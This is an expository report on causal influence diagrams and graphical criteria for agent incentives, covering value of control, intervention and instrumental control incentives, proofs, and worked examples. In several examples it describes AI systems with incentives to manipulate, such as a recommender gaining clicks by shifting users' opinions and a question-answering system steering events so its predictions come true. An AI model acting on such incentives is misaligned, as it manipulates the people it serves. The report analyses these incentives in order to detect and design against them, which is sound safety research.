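# Graphical criteria for control incentives, and what a causal graph can and cannot show about an agent's incentives

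## Decision diagrams, models, and what it means for a graph to allow an incentive

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It shows what an agent decides, what it can observe beforehand, what it is trying to achieve, and which things in its environment affect which others. It developed from the influence diagram, which decision analysts have used since the 1970s to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the diagram to work out what a system that optimises a given objective in a given environment would have reason to do. For example, a recommender rewarded for clicks might get more of them by shifting its users' opinions, and its designers would like to learn that from the diagram before anyone trains the system.

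A diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. Roughly, an agent has this incentive when its effect on X makes a difference to how well it does. Such a path is quick to check for, but finding one does not show that the actual system has the incentive.

### Nodes and arrows

The nodes of the diagram are variables, and the arrows between them never form a loop. One node, D, is the decision. Some problems have several decisions, but the main theorems concern problems with only one. Utility nodes have numerical values, and the agent tries to maximize their sum. Every other variable is a chance node, which some papers call a structure node.

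*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The recommendation is the decision and the user's fitness is the utility. Physical activity is a chance node that affects both fitness and the step count on the user's fitness tracker. The system can read the step count but cannot observe physical activity directly, so the diagram has an arrow to the recommendation from step count but not from physical activity.

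An arrow into the decision node D marks an observation, something the agent knows when it decides. The values of all the observations together form the decision context. All other arrows represent direct causal influence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses the same three kinds of node and the same convention for arrows into decisions.

A directed path follows the arrows forwards. The definition includes paths of length zero, from a node to itself, so a utility node can be the X of the theorem. Fitness, for example, lies at the end of a directed path from the recommendation to fitness.

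Ordinary influence diagrams need not be causal in this full sense, and Everitt and colleagues show in an appendix to the 2021 paper why the theorems require diagrams that are. Suppose that X always copies D, and that U depends on X. Someone could replace the arrow from X to U with one from D to U and still predict the correct probabilities under every policy, because D and X always have the same value. But the redrawn graph has no path from X to U, so an analyst using it would wrongly conclude that X is of no use to the agent. The mistake would show up only if someone intervened on X itself.

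### From a graph to a model

A graph of this kind contains no numbers. It gives no indication of how strongly physical activity affects fitness, or even in which direction. That information belongs to a model. The standard kind is the *structural causal influence model*, which Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, introduced under that name, following a 2002 proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid. It has four parts:

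- a causal influence diagram, with a finite set of possible values (a domain) for each variable and real numbers as the values of the utilities;
- a noise variable for each node, standing for whatever the diagram leaves out;
- a function for every node except D, which fixes the node's value given its parents and its own noise;
- a probability distribution over the noise variables, under which they are independent of one another.

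All the randomness in such a model comes from the noise. Once the noise and the decision are fixed, the value of every other variable can be calculated.

The decision has no function because the agent supplies it. A *policy* is a function that takes the decision context, plus noise if the agent randomises, and returns a decision. Adding a policy turns the model into an ordinary structural causal model, the central object of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which every variable has a function and every event has a probability. An *optimal policy* maximises expected total utility. A model can have several optimal policies, so the definition of an instrumental control incentive refers to all of them.

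Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, uses "causal influence diagram" for a graph together with its probabilities. But the theorems rely on the 2021 definition, in which the term means only the graph.

The same graph can represent very different models. Take D → X → U, where D and X can each be 0 or 1. In one model, X = D and U = 10X, so the agent gets 10 if it chooses 1 and nothing if it chooses 0, and its choice affects U only through X. In another model, X = D but U = 10 regardless of X, so every policy is optimal. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X in the first model but not in the second.

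Both models are *compatible* with the graph, meaning that each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise. In the second model, the function for U takes X as an input but ignores it, which the definition allows. So an arrow allows an influence but doesn't guarantee one. A missing arrow is a stronger claim because it rules out a direct influence. Since this graph has no arrow from D to U, in every compatible model D can affect U only through X.

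### Admits, sound and complete

A graph *admits* an incentive if at least one compatible model has it. The graph D → X → U admits an instrumental control incentive on X because the first model above has one, and the existence of the second model changes nothing. (Carey and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a graph is "compatible with" an incentive. They meant the same thing.)

A *graphical criterion* is a rule that takes a graph and a variable, with nothing else to go on, and either rules the incentive out or leaves it standing. Such a rule can have two virtues:

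- It is *sound* if, whenever it rules out the incentive on X in a graph G, **no** model compatible with G has that incentive.
- It is *complete* if, whenever it does not rule out the incentive on X in G, **at least one** model compatible with G has it.

A sound criterion rules out an incentive only if no model compatible with the graph has it, so a designer can rely on that result without knowing any of the system's functions or probabilities, provided that the graph is right. When a complete criterion fails to rule an incentive out, at least one compatible model has it. That model may be very different from the designer's system, so the designer still does not know whether the system has the incentive.

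Soundness and completeness are not worth much alone, because a rule can be trivially sound by never ruling out an incentive, or trivially complete by always ruling it out.

No criterion that uses only the graph can improve on one that is both sound and complete. Suppose a sharper rule excluded the incentive on X in some graph G where the sound and complete criterion did not. By completeness, the agent has that incentive in some model M compatible with G. The rule takes only G as input, so it gives the same answer for every model compatible with G. That answer is wrong for M, so the rule is unsound. Everitt and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2021 about their criterion for the value of information, which they describe as unique and impossible to improve.

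To do better, the analyst needs information beyond the graph, such as the actual function for U or some measured probabilities. This information narrows the set of possible models. The graphical criterion remains sound, because whatever is true of all the models is true of any subset of them, but it may no longer be complete, because the new information may rule out every model that had the incentive. Even a perfect graphical criterion gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it can't be used to compare the strength of two incentives, as the 2021 paper acknowledges in its discussion.

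Causal reinforcement learning also distinguishes between graph and model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a learning agent's environment as a fully specified structural causal model, and the agent's knowledge of it as something less detailed, such as a causal diagram. In the incentive theorems, the outside analyst has only the diagram, while an optimal policy is optimal in the full model, including its functions and probabilities.

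### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

An instrumental control incentive concerns a hypothetical change in which the decision is different, but only in its effect on X. Stating this exactly requires three ideas, each building on the one before.

Carey and colleagues use the example of a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online. Let D = 1 if the lecture goes online and D = 0 if it does not. X is attendance, in tens of students, and U is the average test mark. The graph has the path D → X → U and also a direct arrow D → U, since students can learn from a recording at home. With invented numbers, let

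X = 8 − 4D + N and U = 20 + 5X + 10D,

where the noise N is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Going online empties some of the seats but helps students directly. The average mark is 65 with the lecture offline and 55 with it online, so the optimal policy is to keep it offline, D = 0.

An *intervention* do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Suppose a small room fixes attendance at 4. With the lecture still offline, the mark under do(X = 4) is 20 + 20 + 0 = 40. The intervention has no effect on D, because influence does not run backwards along an arrow.

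The *potential response* X_d is the value that X would take under the intervention do(D = d). Here X_1 = 4 + N, which is 4 or 6, with an average of 5. If the graph had no directed path from D to X, X_d would equal X for every d, because the lecturer's choice could not affect X.

The *nested counterfactual* U_{X_d} combines the two. We first compute X_d, then set X to that value while keeping the agent's actual decision everywhere else. In the example, attendance drops as if the lecture were online, but there is no recording. This gives U_{X_1} = 20 + 5(4 + N) + 0, which is 40 or 50, with an average of 45. The noise has the same value in both steps because the students, their colds and their timetable clashes are the same.

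| With the policy D = 0 | N = 0 | N = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance X | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Mark U | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Mark under do(X = 4) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Attendance X_1, as if online | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Mark U_{X_1}, online only in its effect on attendance | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Mark under do(D = 1), online in every respect | 50 | 60 | 55 |

Going online would lower marks by 10 on average. The nested counterfactual isolates the effect through attendance, a loss of 20, and the direct benefit of the recording adds back 10. The two effects sum to the total only because the function for U adds the effects of X and D, and in general they need not. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, illustrates the nested counterfactual by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through the variable in question and one that affects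 it in every other way. U_{X_d} is the utility when the first copy takes the value d and the second is unchanged.

The 2019 paper managed without functions and noise, and used conditional probabilities instead. These are enough for interventions, but in general they do not settle counterfactuals. Carey makes the point with a lawn and a sprinkler that runs half the time. In one model, nine lawns in ten are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the tenth is healthy exactly when it is off. In a second model, one lawn in ten is always healthy, one is never healthy, and the other eight depend on the sprinkler. Turn the sprinkler on, and 90% of lawns are healthy in either model. Turn it off, and 10% are. Now pick a lawn that is healthy today and ask how likely it is that it would be healthy with the sprinkler on. The answer is 90% in the first model and 100% in the second. (Carey's printed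 proportions for the second model, 5, 90 and 5 per cent, do not quite reproduce the first model's response to interventions. The ones here do.)

The nested counterfactual U_{X_1} mixes two settings of the decision that exclude each other, online along one arrow and offline along the other. Carey classes such quantities as "cross-world" and reports the criticism that nobody can identify them from data without assumptions that no experiment could test. This does not affect a theorem about graphs and the models compatible with them, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to estimate U_{X_d} for a real recommender.

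### d-separation

Control runs only along the arrows, but information can also travel against them, as when wet ground is evidence of rain. *D-separation* is a way to trace information through the graph. A set Z of known variables d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. A chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C is blocked if B is in Z. A collider A → B ← C is blocked unless B or one of its descendants is in Z. Suppose the system in the calorie example also sees an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count. The path from the estimate back through step count and physical activity to fitness is blocked at the step count, which the system already knows. Given the step count and the recommendation, the estimate adds no information about fitness. Such an observation is called nonrequisite, and the 2019 criterion uses a reduced graph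 that omits the arrows from such observations into the decision.

If Z d-separates two variables, they are independent given Z under every assignment of probabilities to the graph, and if it does not, they are dependent given Z under at least one. As Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2021, this dependence does not imply that an observation with an open path to the utility could be useful to the agent. Suppose that the utility U is 5 for certain when X = 0, and is 0 or 10 with equal probability when X = 1. U depends on X, but its expected value is 5 either way, so knowing X does not help an agent that maximises expected utility. To prove that the graph allows an observation to be useful, one has to build a model in which seeing it raises the highest expected utility the agent can reach.

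## The 2019 criterion: which variables would the agent gain from setting?

Decision analysts were calculating the value of control long before anyone asked about the incentives of AI systems. The *value of control* is the most that a decision maker should pay a wizard to set the probability distribution of one uncertain quantity in whatever way suits the decision maker best. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) describes it this way and compares it with an older measure, the value of clairvoyance, which is the most one should pay to observe a quantity before deciding. Analysts calculated both to check whether a model of a client's problem made sense. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (David and James Matheson, 2005) treats the two calculations as the same kind of exercise, in which the analyst modifies the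 structure of the original problem and compares the results.

Such a calculation needs a complete model, with all its probabilities and utilities. An analyst who had only the graph could use one known condition, that X must be an ancestor of a utility node. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues attributed this condition to Shachter's *Evaluating Influence Diagrams* (1986), which gives an algorithm for finding optimal policies. They knew of no more specific condition.

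The ancestor condition is sound. If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, changing X cannot change the utility, so the agent gains nothing from setting it. But the condition is not complete, because a directed path may run through the decision. If a variable affects only an observation that the agent has no use for, it is still an ancestor of the utility by way of the decision, but the agent gains nothing from controlling it in any model compatible with the graph. The 2019 criterion excludes such variables.

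### Soft interventions

The intervention do(X = x) from the lecture example fixes X at a constant. The wizard can also choose how X depends on its causes. A *soft intervention* on X replaces the function f that determines X with a new function g, which has the same inputs: the parents of X and X's own noise. All other functions in the model stay the same. If g is the constant x, the soft intervention is do(X = x). Shachter and Heckerman give the example of income tax. Controlling it in this sense means choosing a tax for each level of income rather than a single amount.

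In 2019 Everitt and colleagues defined an *intervention incentive* on X as follows. Let U be total utility and U_g the total utility after g has replaced f. The agent has the incentive if

max over π and g of E_π[U_g] > max over π of E_π[U],

where π ranges over policies. The difference between the two sides is the value of control, and the 2021 paper went back to that older name. The agent can always leave X alone by choosing g = f, so the difference is never negative. (The 2019 definition replaces a conditional probability distribution instead of a function. The criterion is the same.)

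An agent's best policy can change when it gains control of a variable. In the lecture example, the average mark was U = 20 + 5X + 10D, where X is attendance and D = 1 means going online. The lecturer's best choice was to stay offline, for an expected mark of 65. If she can also set attendance, which can be 4, 6, 8 or 10 in the model, she sets it to 10. Staying offline would then give a mark of 70. But her only reason to stay offline was that going online lowered attendance, which no longer happens, so she also goes online and gets 20 + 50 + 10 = 80. The value of control over attendance is therefore 80 − 65 = 15.

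Control over a variable can be valuable even when fixing it at a constant gains nothing. Shachter and Heckerman describe a firm that chooses its inventory after seeing a forecast of demand. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" does not raise profit, because the forecast has no effect on demand and a forecast that never varies carries no information. A more accurate forecast does raise profit. If the forecast can take as many values as demand can, the best possible forecast reveals demand exactly, so control over the forecast is worth exactly as much as clairvoyance about demand. Shachter and Heckerman call the gain from the best constant intervention the *value of do*. It is zero for the forecast, and in general it cannot exceed the value of control, because the functions the wizard can choose include the constants.

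The definition also assumes that the intervention affects the rest of the model only through X. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate how this assumption can fail with the monkey's paw, a story in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. The wish changed his wealth, but it also changed something else he cared about, so the value of control over wealth is a poor estimate of what the wish was worth.

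### Observations that the agent can ignore

An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and all the other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision, and *requisite* otherwise. Other utility nodes don't count because the agent cannot affect them, so information about them doesn't help it.

Deleting the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision gives the *reduced graph*, which the 2021 paper calls the minimal reduction. It is safe to delete these arrows all at once, even though the test considers each observation on its own. Suppose that a system has two thermometers that always agree. Each is useless given the other, but a system that discards both has no information about the temperature. The d-separation test keeps both if the temperature affects the utility. In the graph, the temperature has an arrow to each thermometer,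 so an open path runs from each thermometer back through the temperature to the utility, even given the other's reading. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in general, if each of two sets of variables is d-separated from the utility given the other set and some further variables, then the two sets together are d-separated from the utility given those further variables alone.

The criterion is then short:

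**A graph admits an intervention incentive on a variable X, other than the decision, if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node.**

### The fitness tracker, node by node

The full version of the calorie example adds the tracker's firmware, which affects the step count. The system still receives the step count and the estimated walking distance, which is the step count times 0.8 metres.

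The first job is to test the two observations. The estimated walking distance has three kinds of path to fitness, and all are blocked:

- The path back through the step count and physical activity stops, as before, at the step count.
- The path forward through the recommendation stops at the recommendation, which counts as known in the test.
- A third path goes from the estimate into the recommendation, back out to the step count, and on through physical activity to fitness. The recommendation is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens the path there, but the step count still blocks it.

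The estimate is nonrequisite, so its arrow into the recommendation is removed. The step count is requisite because the path from it back to physical activity and forward to fitness contains nothing that the system observes, so its arrow stays. The remaining step is to look for directed paths to fitness.

| Variable | Directed path to fitness in the reduced graph | What control over it could offer |
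|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The path of length zero | The utility itself |
| Physical activity | Physical activity → fitness | Direct control |
| Step count | Step count → recommendation → fitness | Better information |
| Tracker firmware | Firmware → step count → recommendation → fitness | Better information |
| Estimated walking distance | None | Nothing |

All five variables are ancestors of fitness in the original graph, so Shachter's condition would not have ruled out any of them. The reduced graph rules out the estimated walking distance, because even full control over that estimate would not help a system that already has the step count.

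For the other variables, the 2019 paper separates two reasons for wanting control. A path that avoids the decision gives a *direct* intervention incentive, even if it passes through many other variables. A path through the decision gives an *indirect* incentive, or an incentive for information, provided that X is also linked to a utility node by an undirected path that is open given the decision and the observations. The firmware meets this condition. Its undirected path runs to the step count, back along the arrow from physical activity, and then on to fitness. The step count is a collider on this path, and the path is open because the system observes the step count. A firmware update makes the step count a better guide to activity, so the system can give better advice. A variable can have both kinds of incentive.

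These labels describe the shape of a path, which does not always match how the agent would gain. Suppose fitness depends only on whether calorie intake matches physical activity, so that no activity level is better than any other. The system would still gain from fixing activity at a known level, because it would no longer have to guess the level. This seems to be a gain in information, but the 2019 labels classify it as direct control because the path from activity to fitness does not pass through the recommendation.

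Wanting to control a variable is also different from wanting to observe it. Everitt and colleagues show this by adding two more variables to the example. One is the tracker's designer, whose skill affects the firmware. If the system already knows everything about the firmware, learning about the designer adds nothing, but control over the designer has value because a more skilful one would have made a better tracker. The other is dirty gym clothes, a side effect of exercise. Seeing them gives the system some evidence of activity that the step count may have missed, especially if the user takes the tracker off in the gym. Controlling them has no value, because making them dirty by other means wouldn't improve the user's fitness.

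### Why the criterion is sound

Proving soundness means showing that if the reduced graph has no directed path from X to a utility node, the agent gains nothing from controlling X in any compatible model. The proof uses the lemma that some optimal policy ignores all nonrequisite observations.

Write r for the values of the requisite observations and n for the values of the nonrequisite ones, and count only the utility nodes downstream of the decision. Since d-separation implies independence, every decision d satisfies

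E[U | r, n, d] = E[U | r, d].

Changing n therefore doesn't change the expected utility of any decision. A policy that picks, for each r, a decision with the highest value of E[U | r, d] is optimal in every context and never uses n. The argument can leave out the utility nodes that are not downstream of the decision because the choice of policy doesn't affect them. The lemma guarantees only that *some* optimal policy ignores n, because an agent that is indifferent between two decisions may use an irrelevant observation to break the tie.

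(The 2021 proof builds its policy in a slightly different way. It starts from any optimal policy and has the agent always act as if the nonrequisite observations had one fixed value. As printed, this has a small gap. If the fixed walking estimate is 4 kilometres, it never occurs together with a count of 10,000 steps, and an optimal policy may recommend anything at all for a combination that never occurs. Choosing the fixed value separately for each r, from those that can occur with it, closes the gap.)

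Everitt and colleagues use the lemma to prove the result with a chain of equalities. Let M be a model compatible with the graph, let g be any replacement for the function of X, and let M_g be M with g in place of that function. Let π be an optimal policy for M_g, and let π* be an optimal policy for M_g that ignores the nonrequisite observations.

1. **E_π[U_g] in M = E_π[U] in M_g.** The left side adds the policy first and changes X afterwards, while the right side does these in the opposite order. The resulting model is the same.
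2. **E_π[U] in M_g = E_π\*[U] in M_g.** Both policies are optimal in M_g. The lemma guarantees that π* exists, since M_g is itself a model compatible with the original graph.
3. **E_π\*[U] in M_g = E_π\*[U] in the reduced version of M_g.** The reduced version lacks the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision, and π* did not use them.
4. **E_π\*[U] in the reduced version of M_g = E_π\*[U] in the reduced version of M.** This puts the old function for X back. The swap can affect only X and its descendants, and by assumption no utility node is among these in the reduced graph.
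5. **E_π\*[U] in the reduced version of M = E_π\*[U] in M.** Restoring the missing arrows changes nothing, because π* goes on ignoring them.
6. **E_π\*[U] in M ≤ max over all policies of E[U] in M.** The agent could have used π* without any control over X.

The full chain shows that the agent can get no more with g in place than without it. Since g was arbitrary, the value of control is zero.

The second step depends on the rule that g may use only the existing parents of X. If the wizard could make the estimated walking distance depend directly on physical activity, the new model would contain an influence that has no arrow in the graph. The estimate might then be better than the step count, and the lemma would no longer justify ignoring it. So the criterion covers only control within the graph as drawn and gives no guarantee against an agent that can create new connections.

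The 2019 proof is much shorter. Its steps are that X affects only nonrequisite observations, that these can never affect the optimal decision, and that an intervention on X therefore cannot affect expected utility. The idea is right, but "never" is too strong when more than one decision is optimal, and the proof doesn't account for the agent possibly choosing a new policy once X has changed. The longer chain deals with both points.

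### Why the criterion is complete

To prove that the criterion is complete, one starts with a directed path from X to a utility node in the reduced graph and constructs a compatible model in which the agent gains from controlling X. The construction depends on whether the path passes through the decision.

If the path avoids the decision, the model can have X equal 0, each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and everything else equal 0. The utility is then 0 whatever the agent does, but an intervention that sets X to 1 raises it to 1. In the tracker example, this is a world in which fitness equals physical activity and the user never exercises.

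If the path passes through the decision, control over X can help the agent only by improving what it knows. The simplest such model has five variables. S is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent does not see it. The agent sees W = X·S, chooses D from −1, 0 and 1, and receives U = S·D, so it does best when D matches S. In the tracker example, S is physical activity, W is the step count, D is the recommendation, U is fitness, and X is the firmware. The firmware is broken at first, with X = 0.

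| | S = −1 | S = 1 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation W when X = 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Utility of choosing any fixed d | −d | d | 0 |
| Observation W when X = 1 | −1 | 1 | |
| Utility of choosing D = W | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With X = 0, the agent always sees a zero, so its decision cannot depend on S. Any gain when S has one sign is offset by an equal loss when S has the other, which gives every decision an expected utility of 0. Randomising between decisions therefore doesn't help. With X = 1, the agent sees S itself, copies it, and gets a utility of S·S = 1 every time. The best expected utility rises from 0 to 1, so control over X is worth 1, even though X affects the utility only through the agent's own decision.

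The same numbers show why the definition needs soft interventions. Suppose the variable to be controlled is the step count W, and its original function ignores S and always returns 0. Setting W to a constant 1 or −1 tells the agent nothing about S, so it is worth zero. But S is a parent of W in the graph, so a soft intervention can set W = S, which is worth 1. The printed 2021 proof needs a small repair here, because it always uses the constant intervention X = 1, which fails if X lies on the path that carries information from S to the agent. In that case, the new function has to restore the dependence on S, as in the 2019 proof when X is an observation.

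Some graphs have no such S. An observation can be requisite only because it helps the agent interpret other observations, and the proof must cover this case too. Suppose that two independent hidden signs, S₀ and S₁, are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and that the utility is U = S₁·D. The agent sees W = X·S₀ and O = S₀·S₁. With X = 1, neither observation is useful alone. W reveals S₀, which does not affect the utility, and O reveals only whether the signs agree, so S₁ is still equally likely to be −1 or 1. Together they determine S₁, since W·O = S₀·S₀·S₁ = S₁, so the agent chooses D = W·O and gets a utility of 1. With X = 0, W is always 0, so the agent has only O to use and its best expected utility is 0.

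The general construction extends this to a chain of any length. By the definition of a requisite observation, an open path leads from W to a utility node downstream of the decision. The proof places hidden signs S₀ to S_m at the points where arrows fork outwards along that path. Each collider takes the product of the signs on either side, and an observation Oᵢ downstream of it copies the result. The utility is S_m·D. Multiplying W by all the Oᵢ makes every sign except the last appear twice. Each pair equals 1, so the product is S_m and the agent can choose D to match it. Without W, the agent learns only where the sign changes along the chain. Flipping every sign at once would produce the same observations, so S_m is still equally likely to be −1 or 1, and no policy has an expected utility above 0.

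Graphs in which these paths cross or share variables need some routine adjustments. The 2021 proof reroutes paths that intersect and modifies the functions where two of the named variables are the same node.

This construction also explains why the criterion uses the reduced graph. If the only observation between X and the decision were nonrequisite, there would be no open path to place the signs along, and the agent would have nothing useful to learn from the observation. The models are contrived, with utilities that depend only on a product of signs. The 2019 paper acknowledges that its criterion can overestimate the incentives in any particular model.

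### A question-answering system

Everitt and colleagues applied the criterion to a system whose only goal is to answer questions correctly. People act on the answers, so the system can influence events even though it looks safe and has no other way to affect the world. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the company to fail. In the diagram, the answer affects the state of the world, and the reward depends on the question, the answer and the state of the world. A directed path leads from the state of the world to the reward without passing through the answer, so the graph admits a direct intervention incentive on the state of the world, meaning that the system would gain if the world matched its answers.

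The 2019 paper then examines a remedy that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, the counterfactual oracle. After each question, a biased coin determines whether people read the system's answer. On heads, they read it, and the system's reward is 0 whether or not the answer was right. On tails, nobody reads it. Once the true answer is known, a machine compares the two and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

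Each outcome of the coin has its own diagram. When people read the answer, the reward is constant and has no incoming arrows. No path then leads from the state of the world to the reward, so the criterion rules out an intervention incentive on the state of the world. When nobody reads the answer, the diagram loses the arrow from the answer to the state of the world but keeps the one from the state of the world to the reward. The criterion therefore still allows the incentive, even though the system cannot influence the state of the world.

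## Why the 2019 criterion was revised in 2020

The verdict on the counterfactual oracle illustrates a general problem with the 2019 definition. In 2020 Carey and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, objected that the definition counts events the agent cannot bring about. A chess program would win at once if its opponent resigned, so it always has an intervention incentive on immediate resignation, even if none of its moves could lead to one. By contrast, the program can often capture its opponent's queen, and an observer can expect it to try. A list of intervention incentives includes both kinds of event, so it overstates what shapes the agent's policy.

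The 2019 paper's other main notion had the same problem. An agent has an *observation incentive* on a variable if it would do better by seeing that variable before it decides. A pilot therefore has an observation incentive on altitude even when the altimeter is broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues replaced this notion with the *response incentive*, which applies to a variable only if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. Similarly, their replacement for the intervention incentive applies only to variables that the agent can affect.

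### What the 2019 authors had already noticed

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues knew that their definition covered variables the agent could not influence, so they chose the name "intervention incentive". "Control incentive" would have fitted better with the older term "value of control", but to them "control" suggested something the agent does within the model, while "intervention" suggested a change from outside. They also wanted talk of incentives to predict behaviour, so an incentive to *control* a variable should exist only if that variable is downstream of a decision. For other variables, they were content to say that the agent would *value* control, since that need not predict anything the agent does.

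The interpretation of a positive result also depended on where X lies in the diagram. If X is a utility node, the result is trivial. If X is some other descendant of the decision, the agent may try to control it as an instrumental goal, that is, as a way to gain utility. If X is not a descendant of the decision, and the model is literally true, the agent cannot influence X, just as people who wish gravity were weaker cannot weaken it.

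In 2019, an analyst who wanted to predict behaviour had to apply the criterion and then check whether X was downstream of the decision. The 2020 revision made that check part of the incentive's definition, which shortened the list of variables that qualify. It also changed what the incentive measures in a particular model, and this matters more than the shorter list.

### The 2020 definition

Carey and colleagues build their definition in two steps. In the first, they imagine a lecturer who could set X directly to any value, and who would want to do so if some intervention do(X = x) gave a higher utility than leaving X alone. But a real lecturer can affect X only through her decision, so the second step replaces the arbitrary value x with the potential response X_d, which gives the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}.

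A model has a *control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π\*, there are a decision context c with positive probability and an alternative decision d such that

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π\*[U | c].

This is the instrumental control incentive under its earlier name. Statisticians call the difference between the two sides a *natural indirect effect* of the decision on utility through X.

The original lecture example has no observations, so it has only one context. Under the only optimal policy, staying offline, U_{X_1} averages 45 and U averages 65, so the lecturer has an instrumental control incentive on attendance.

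The definition requires only that the two sides differ, and U_{X_d} may be the larger. Suppose a recording adds 30 marks instead of 10. Going online now gives an average of 20 + 25 + 30 = 75, which is more than the 65 from staying offline, so the lecturer goes online and loses part of her audience. If attendance were what it would have been offline, the average would be 20 + 45 + 30 = 95. She still has the incentive on attendance, even though her optimal policy reduces attendance and this lowers the average mark by 20. The incentive means that her effect on attendance changes the marks, but the change can be for the worse.

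The words "every optimal policy" exclude cases where the agent can do equally well without using X. For example, a recommender might choose among three posts. The first changes the user's opinion and gets a click only because of that change. The second leaves the user's opinion alone and gets a click whatever that opinion is. The third neither changes the opinion nor gets a click. Showing either of the first two is optimal, but the policy of showing the second fails the test because its click doesn't depend on the user's opinion. The model therefore has no instrumental control incentive on opinion. A recommender trained in this setting might still settle on the first post and get its clicks by changing the user's opinion.

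For each optimal policy, one context and one alternative decision are enough, and they may differ between policies. If a lecturer knows how many graduate students she has, and her effect on attendance matters only in years when she has few, she has the incentive as long as such years sometimes occur.

### The two criteria applied to the lecture

The new definition comes with the familiar path criterion, which requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. Carey and colleagues illustrate it by adding three variables to the lecture example. Two of them, student illness and the number of graduate students, affect attendance. The lecturer can consider the number of graduate students when she decides, but she cannot know in advance who will be ill. The third variable is the reviews of her recent paper, which she has also seen.

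| Variable | 2019 criterion (path to test performance in the reduced graph) | 2020 criterion (path from the decision through the variable to test performance) |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Allows the incentive | Allows the incentive |
| Test performance | Allows it, by the path of length zero | Allows it, at the end of the path |
| Student illness | Allows it, through attendance | Rules it out: the decision does not affect illness |
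| Number of graduate students | Allows it, through attendance | Rules it out: the decision does not affect enrolment |
| Paper reviews | Rules it out: the observation is nonrequisite | Rules it out: the decision does not affect the reviews |

The criteria disagree about illness and the number of graduate students. The lecturer might well gain if fewer students were ill, but putting a lecture online will not cure their illness. The number of graduate students is relevant to her decision because it may affect which option is better, so the 2020 paper gives it a response incentive.

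Both criteria rule out the paper reviews, for different reasons. The text of the 2020 paper wrongly says that the lecturer could benefit from magically intervening on any variable in the diagram. Controlling the reviews would not help her, as the paper's description of the same diagram correctly says. The reviews have a directed path to test performance only through the decision, and they give her no information about the test.

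The 2020 criterion is much stricter in the fitness tracker example. The 2019 criterion allowed four variables there, but the recommendation affects only one of them, fitness. The 2020 criterion therefore rules out physical activity, the step count and the firmware.

The revised criterion also gives a simpler result for the counterfactual oracle. Whether or not people read the answer, the path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward is missing an arrow, so the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world. For an ordinary question-answering system, the path is complete, so the incentive remains possible.

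### How the criteria are related

In all these examples, the new criterion allows the incentive only where the old one does. This holds for every graph with a single decision. Leaving aside the decision itself, **the variables that the 2020 criterion allows are exactly those that the 2019 criterion allows and that are also descendants of the decision.**

Suppose first that the new criterion allows an incentive on X. Then a directed path leads from the decision D to X, and another leads from X to a utility node. The second path cannot pass through D, because the two paths would then form a loop and the diagram has none. The reduced graph omits only some arrows into D, so it still contains the second path, and the 2019 criterion also allows an incentive on X.

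For the other direction, suppose X is a descendant of D and the 2019 criterion allows it. Then there is a path from D to X, and the path from X to a utility node in the reduced graph also exists in the original graph. Joining the two gives the path that the 2020 criterion requires.

The new criterion needs no d-separation test. The analyst can skip finding nonrequisite observations because that step affects only variables upstream of the decision, which the new criterion already excludes.

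Incentives for better information also disappear from the list. An agent gains information by controlling something that affects its observations, such as the firmware of the step counter, and everything that affects an observation is upstream of the decision. The system reads the step count before it recommends a calorie intake, so it would have to install better firmware before that reading. A diagram with one decision has no earlier decision in which to do this. The restriction matters because systems that act repeatedly can use one action to improve what they will know at the next.

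### Why neither incentive implies the other in a single model

Because the new criterion allows a subset of what the old one allows, an instrumental control incentive can look like value of control with an extra condition. Everitt and colleagues encouraged this reading in 2021 by calling the new notion a refinement of the older one. They split the question of whether an agent would use its decision to control X into whether controlling X is useful and whether it is possible.

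The description is accurate for graphs but not for individual models, as four small examples show. The comparison is this report's own, although the first model is the simplest case of one that Carey and colleagues use to prove their criterion complete. All four models have the graph D → X → U, with no observations. D can be 0 or 1, and X always equals D. The models differ in the values X could in principle take and in how U depends on X.

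| Possible values of X | Utility | Best without control over X | Best with control over X | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | U = X | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 2 | U = 1 if X = 2, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 0, 1, 2 | U = X | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | U = 0 always | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

In the first model, the only optimal policy is D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under D = 0, the utility would fall to 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. But the value of control for X is zero, because the agent's decision already gives X the best possible value.

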